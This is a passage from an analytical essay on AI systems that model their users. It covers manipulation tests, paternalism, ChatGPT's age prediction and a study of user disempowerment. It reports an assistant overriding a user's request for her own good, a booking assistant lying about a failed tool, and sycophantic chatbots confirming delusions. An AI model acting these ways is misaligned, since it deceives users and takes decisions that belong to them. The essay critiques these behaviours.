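Manipulation is commonly defined as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency, but nobody can observe this directly. We can ask whether the person would reject the influence if she knew what the system had inferred about her, what it was trying to achieve, and how its message was meant to work. The airline customer would presumably reject it, but a beginner whose assistant explains taxes more slowly because it has inferred that he is new to them presumably wouldn't.

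Often nobody can ask the person, but an auditor can compare how the system treats two people with the same interests, one of whom gives in more easily. If it advises them differently, it is probably responding to that weakness and not to their interests. The gameable users described by Williams and colleagues fit this pattern, as does Ana in the retraining example. If her choices didn't depend on the order of the list, the assistant's estimate would stay at 60%, but because they do, the list becomes more and more slanted. Neither version of the test depends on what the system intends, so both can be used in cases like Ana's, where nobody intended to steer her.

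The comparison works only if we can separate a weakness from an interest. Being short of money makes the airline customer easier to pressure, but it is also a good reason to take the refund. Jiang and colleagues had two language models judge the replies. The models' agreement was 0.85 out of 1 on whether a reply promoted the hidden goal, but only 0.60 on whether it exploited the customer's situation. Classifiers trained on such judgments recognized exploitation with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, but did worse on weaknesses missing from their training data. An auditor therefore needs a list of the ways people can be vulnerable, and might overlook someone like Ana, who is vulnerable because of a promise.

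The comparison also misses a system that manipulates everyone equally. The booking assistant lied to users regardless of their character, because none of them could see that the tool had failed. Asking what users would accept if they knew about the lie would still identify it as manipulation.

But knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily stop it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) finds a similar result in a mathematical model. Users who know that a chatbot may flatter them spiral into false beliefs much less often than those who don't, but some still do. The test must therefore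 be whether people approve of the influence, not whether it persists after a warning.

Disclosure can cause the change it is supposed to guard against. The students in the restaurant experiment adopted the label because the researchers told them the advertisement reflected their behavior. If the assistant tells Ana that it has classed her as burned out, so that she can object, she may wonder whether it is right. It would probably be safer to show her the evidence first ("you don't answer messages on Friday nights") and ask what it means.

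Her answer may also depend on when someone asks. Bob would reject the conspiracy theories today and defend them in a month. Asking beforehand doesn't fully solve this, because a person who dislikes opera may refuse an influence that he would later be grateful for. Requiring approval both before and after comes close to requiring unambiguous desirability, which forbids much useful help.

Developers can measure part of the effect without asking anyone, at least for steering. They could put Ana's assignments in random order one week in ten. If she picks A 60% of the time in those weeks and 90% in the others, the order of the list accounts for the difference. If she picks A 90% of the time in the random weeks too, either she always preferred it or seeing it first nine weeks in ten has made picking it a habit. The developers could find out which only from a record of her choices before the assistant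 arrived.

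## When acting on a model of someone is paternalism

An assistant can be open with someone and still override her. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to put her forward for a client project. The assistant has classed her as burned out, so it leaves her name off the list for her own good and tells her why. The objection is paternalism rather than manipulation, because the assistant has hidden nothing. The four positions' third disagreement is over what a system may do when its model of a person conflicts with what the person says.

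Acting on a model of someone often isn't paternalistic. If Ana has never said how long she likes her replies, an assistant that guesses isn't overriding anything. If it advises her against joining a project but still submits her name, it disagrees with her without restricting her. If it leaves her name off because Dev would have to finish her work, it restricts her, but for Dev's sake rather than her own.

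### How a choice becomes a mistake

Value learning gets to this point by treating some choices as errors. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people are present-biased, which means that they give disproportionate weight to immediate gratification even when it conflicts with their longer-term goals. Suppose that accepting a project gives Ana an immediate benefit of 5, such as her manager's thanks, and costs her c in effort later. If β is the weight she gives to later costs, she accepts when

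5 − βc > 0

The assistant sees that she accepts. If β is 1, she has no bias, and her acceptance shows that c is below 5 and the project is good for her. If β is 0.5, her acceptance shows only that c is below 10. Suppose the assistant assumes 0.5 and estimates c at 8 from what it has learned about burned-out employees. These values correctly predict that she accepts, since 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, which is positive. The assistant then removes the bias to find what she "truly" prefers, gets 5 − 8 = −3, and leaves her off the list.

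Neither 0.5 nor 8 came from Ana. Her acceptance fits equally well with no bias and a cost of 3, which would make the project worth 2 to her, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem her behavior can't determine which explanation is right. She can say that she isn't tired and wants the project, but the assistant may reason that a burned-out person who takes on too much would say exactly that. If it treats what she says as another symptom, she has no way left to correct it.

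### Whether there is a true preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the same procedure in their own field, economics, in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. Behavioral economists often start from people's actual choices, remove whatever they attribute to psychological error, and treat the remainder as what people really want. Infante and colleagues argue that this pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

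A standard example is a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues imagine a similar customer with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control. He might still want whichever food he sees first, and his reasoning would contain no error to correct. Similarly, if Ana likes the idea of a project on Monday morning and dislikes it on Thursday evening, an assistant that looks for her true preference may have to pick one reaction and call the other a bias, even if neither is an error.

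The objection applies when a system corrects a weight, such as β, and the person may never agree with the correction. It doesn't cover every mistake. If the customer is allergic to nuts and takes the cake without knowing it contains them, he will change his mind when someone tells him. He and the person who corrects him agree about what he wants.

The best reply is that people do regret choices and ask for protection from them. Kanwal and Tran describe how people plan to wait for a larger reward while it is far off, then take the smaller one when the moment comes. Some know they do this. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that locked up their money until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of those offered it opened one.

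This is good evidence that people can want restrictions on their own later choices, and a system that ignored such requests would serve them badly. But the bank's customers asked for the lock. Their example supports an assistant that holds Ana to a limit she has set, not one that predicts she will regret a project and decides for her. Suppose 70% of employees with records like hers later regretted taking on such projects. She would probably like to know that before she applies. The other 30% were glad they did it, and Ana may have reasons that aren't in her record to think she is one of them.

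### ChatGPT's age prediction

Most adults would resent a system that made such decisions for them, but most people accept that someone should make some decisions for children. OpenAI now relies partly on inference to identify which ChatGPT users are children. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the prediction model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the owner's stated age. The help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics that people talk about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered. It can also change, so a user may lose access to the adult version after months of using it.

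If the model estimates that someone may be under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens. This version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. It shows no advertisements. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes further changes from August, including reminders to take breaks and a tutoring mode that the chatbot suggests to teenagers who want their homework done for them.

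An adult whose account moves by mistake gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. They must take a live selfie or upload a government ID, and in Italy they may have to do both. An outside company, Persona, checks these, deletes them within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then removes the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age. The account settings show which age category applies but don't let anyone edit their date of birth. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes users who would rather cancel than send a selfie. They are in an awkward position, because verification, which OpenAI offers as the way to stop the guessing, requires them to disclose more than the guess was based on. (OpenAI also accepts objections by email.)

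An adult wrongly classified as a minor who is happy to show an ID can see and correct the category, so OpenAI has hardly imposed it on them. It has imposed the category on an adult who has no suitable ID and won't take a selfie. A 16-year-old whom the system classifies correctly can't leave the category until she turns 18. The category is accurate, but she still has no say over it, so the restriction needs some other justification.

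OpenAI's justification is that teenagers differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control, emotional regulation and how much their peers influence them. It also argues that identifying teenagers lets it treat adults as adults. Neither argument depends on what a particular teenager truly wants, so the objection by Infante and colleagues doesn't apply. But the category is crude, since a cautious 17-year-old gets the same restrictions as a reckless one. One defense is that testing each teenager's maturity would be far more intrusive, and that everyone eventually outgrows the category.

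### Two kinds of error

The system can leave minors in the adult version or put adults in the teen version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. No comparable figure seems to be public for adults put in the teen version, but TechRadar reports that this has happened to "more than a few" subscribers.

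Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by a nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested the first kind of error. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote like young adolescents about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. In about 1,000 prompts over seven days, no account moved to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The test can't establish an error rate, because the testers were playing roles on a handful of accounts and the system may need more than a week. But it shows that a chatbot can write as though it knows someone's age while the software that should protect them does nothing. OpenAI disputes the whole assessment. Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children* reports the company's response that much of the testing may have taken place before parental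 controls were fully active, but this doesn't explain the result on age.

OpenAI says that it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure. Whether this is right depends on how bad each error is. Let M be the harm of leaving a minor in the adult version, A the harm of putting an adult in the teen version, and p the probability that a user is a minor. The teen version does less expected harm when

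p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M)

If M is ten times A, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The safer default is then reasonable, but about ten out of eleven users just above the threshold are adults.

The totals can also be compared, though only as an illustration. Common Sense Media cites a claim of over a billion weekly ChatGPT users. Suppose about 100 million of them are minors and 900 million are adults. If the age prediction misses 12% of minors, that is 12 million people, or fewer if many of them state their age truthfully and so don't depend on the prediction. If it places 2% of adults in the teen version, that is 18 million. Suppose a stricter setting would miss only 6% of minors but misplace 5% of adults. It would protect 6 million more minors and restrict 27 million more adults, so it is worth adopting if missing a minor is more than 4.5 times as bad as misplacing an adult.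 If half of the misplaced adults could correct the mistake with almost no effort, that threshold would fall to about 2.25. An easy appeal therefore helps teenagers too, because it makes a cautious setting easier to justify.

### People who hand over the decision

Some adults want a chatbot to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic and academia looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations and summarized them in groups, to protect users' privacy.

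Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They looked for three corresponding kinds of distortion. Reality distortion includes Claude confirming a user's belief that relatives and intelligence services were persecuting them. In value judgment distortion, users let the chatbot decide what is right or who is a good person. Action distortion includes Claude writing people's romantic messages in full and giving instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending them.

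Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These figures measure potential harm because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values or does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The doctor therefore has the power to override the patient, but she uses it only if she acts against what the patient thinks best. Signs of actual distortion were rarer, at 0.048% for reality and 0.018% for action, with none for value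 judgments. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

The ratings are also approximate. The model that made them was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" that should have been "severe" as agreement.

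In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored answers higher when they had more of this potential. Training on approval may therefore encourage distortion, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could also reflect a robust desire to defer.

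Claude should still be willing to draft such messages. Someone who finds it hard to put feelings into words may send a draft gladly and never regret it, and their transcript might look the same as that of someone who does. A chatbot that refused both people for their own good would be sorting them into a category of risky users. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. Claude could instead ask what the user wants to say before writing anything.

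### Who guides changing preferences

Kanwal and Tran would go further than asking. They argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and that all of these change, partly through interaction with technology. If AI systems inevitably shape what people want, then satisfying people's current preferences is not enough. Their alternative, Constructive Alignment, treats alignment as a control problem. A controller repeatedly adjusts a system to keep its path within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with temperature. Here the path is the way a person's preferences develop. Kanwal and Tran want that development to remain coherent, grounded in evidence, safe from manipulation, empowering under uncertainty, and endorsed by the person on reflection.

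They are right that a system can't entirely avoid influencing people, since even the order in which it lists Ana's assignments can affect what she picks. Measuring that influence is also sensible. But a controller needs a target, and someone has to set it. Ana wants to keep her promise, but she also wants to do well at client work, which sometimes happens on Friday evenings. An assistant that aims to make her preferences more coherent could do so by weakening either one. Her employer might prefer that it weaken her wish to keep the promise.

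Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health agencies deliberately shape preferences, for example by discouraging smoking. But these institutions usually act in public and answer to voters, courts or parents. An employer that configures an assistant may answer to nobody for changing Ana's attitude to Friday evenings.

Ana is the obvious person to set the direction. If she asks for help in learning to turn down extra work, an assistant that encourages her to do so is helping her carry out her own plan. But the assistant can influence what she asks for. Even neutral-looking questions affect the answers. In experiments Kanwal and Tran cite, people favored a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Ana's endorsement would mean more if she had written down her aim before the assistant started working on it and reviewed it from time to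 time with someone the assistant doesn't advise.

### One default for everyone

A developer could avoid guessing about people by treating them all alike, but this also does harm, as the age example shows. The table uses the same partly invented figures as before. A minor in the adult version counts as 10 units of harm, and an adult in the teen version counts as 1. For the policy of relying on stated age, 40% of minors are assumed to lie about their age and no adults are.

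| Policy | Minors in the adult version | Adults in the teen version | Total harm (millions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult version for everyone | 100 million | 0 | 1,000 |
| Teen version for everyone | 0 | 900 million | 900 |
| Rely on stated age | 40 million | 0 | 400 |
| Predict age | 12 million | 18 million | 138 |
| Predict age, stricter setting | 6 million | 45 million | 105 |

With these numbers, even a mediocre prediction causes much less harm than either default. Asking users their age would do as well as the first prediction only if fewer than 14% of minors lied. Weighting the two errors differently could change the ranking. If they were equally bad, for instance, relying on stated age would cause only 40 million units of harm, compared with 51 million for the stricter prediction and 100 million for giving everyone the adult version.

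The totals don't show who bears the harm. Suppose an assistant without user models delivers every message immediately, and this suits 95 employees out of 100. The other five, including Ana, get interrupted every Friday. Random mistakes would at least be spread among all the employees, but a single default fails the same people each time, who are likely to be people its designers didn't have in mind. The default also treats Ana as a member of a category in the broad sense, the typical employee.

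Still, a uniform default has some advantages. Nobody has to watch Ana, the default implies nothing about her, and she can find out what it is by asking a colleague. If she can also change it with a switch, the assistant can accommodate her without inferring why she wants the change. This would work well for Friday messages, where nobody has a reason to set the switch dishonestly.

### What each remedy removes

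The usual remedies each deal with a different part of what makes a category an imposition.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | In ChatGPT's age prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the person | A category they had no part in choosing | Dishonest answers, and the effect of the question's wording | Users state an age when they sign up |
| Showing them the model | A category they cannot see | A label they may be unable to change, or may come to believe | The settings show the age category |
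| A right to correct it | A category they cannot get out of | The work of correcting it, and any harm already done | Adults can verify their age with a selfie or ID |
| Reversible defaults | Lasting effects of a wrong guess | The guess itself, and whatever cannot be undone | The account stays active, and adults can get the adult version back |

Showing someone a category without letting her correct it only tells her how the system will treat her. Participants who tried the TalkTuner dashboard wanted to both see and correct their categories. A right to correct a hidden category is even less useful, since she won't know there is anything to correct. Reversible defaults help people who never look at their settings, but only if the system stops to check before it does something permanent. If the assistant leaves Ana off the list and the project goes to Dev, changing her profile a week later won't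 get her the project.

A right to correct also depends on how much proof the system demands. It makes sense to ask for more when people have a reason to lie and the lie could hurt them or others. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version may well claim to be 18, so it's reasonable to ask for evidence that most adults can easily give. Ana gains nothing by lying about why she keeps Friday evenings free, so her word should be enough there, and for the client project too. No document certifies that a person isn't burned out, so if the assistant won't believe her without proof, she has no way to correct it.

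None of these remedies helps people who aren't using the system. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sometimes described people in users' lives as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and that other people's states of mind were the most common subject of potential reality distortion. A chatbot may tell someone who describes a quarrel that their partner is a narcissist. The partner can't see or dispute the label, but may lose the relationship because of it. The chatbot can avoid this only by not making the diagnosis. It could discuss what the partner reportedly did and point out that it has heard only one side.
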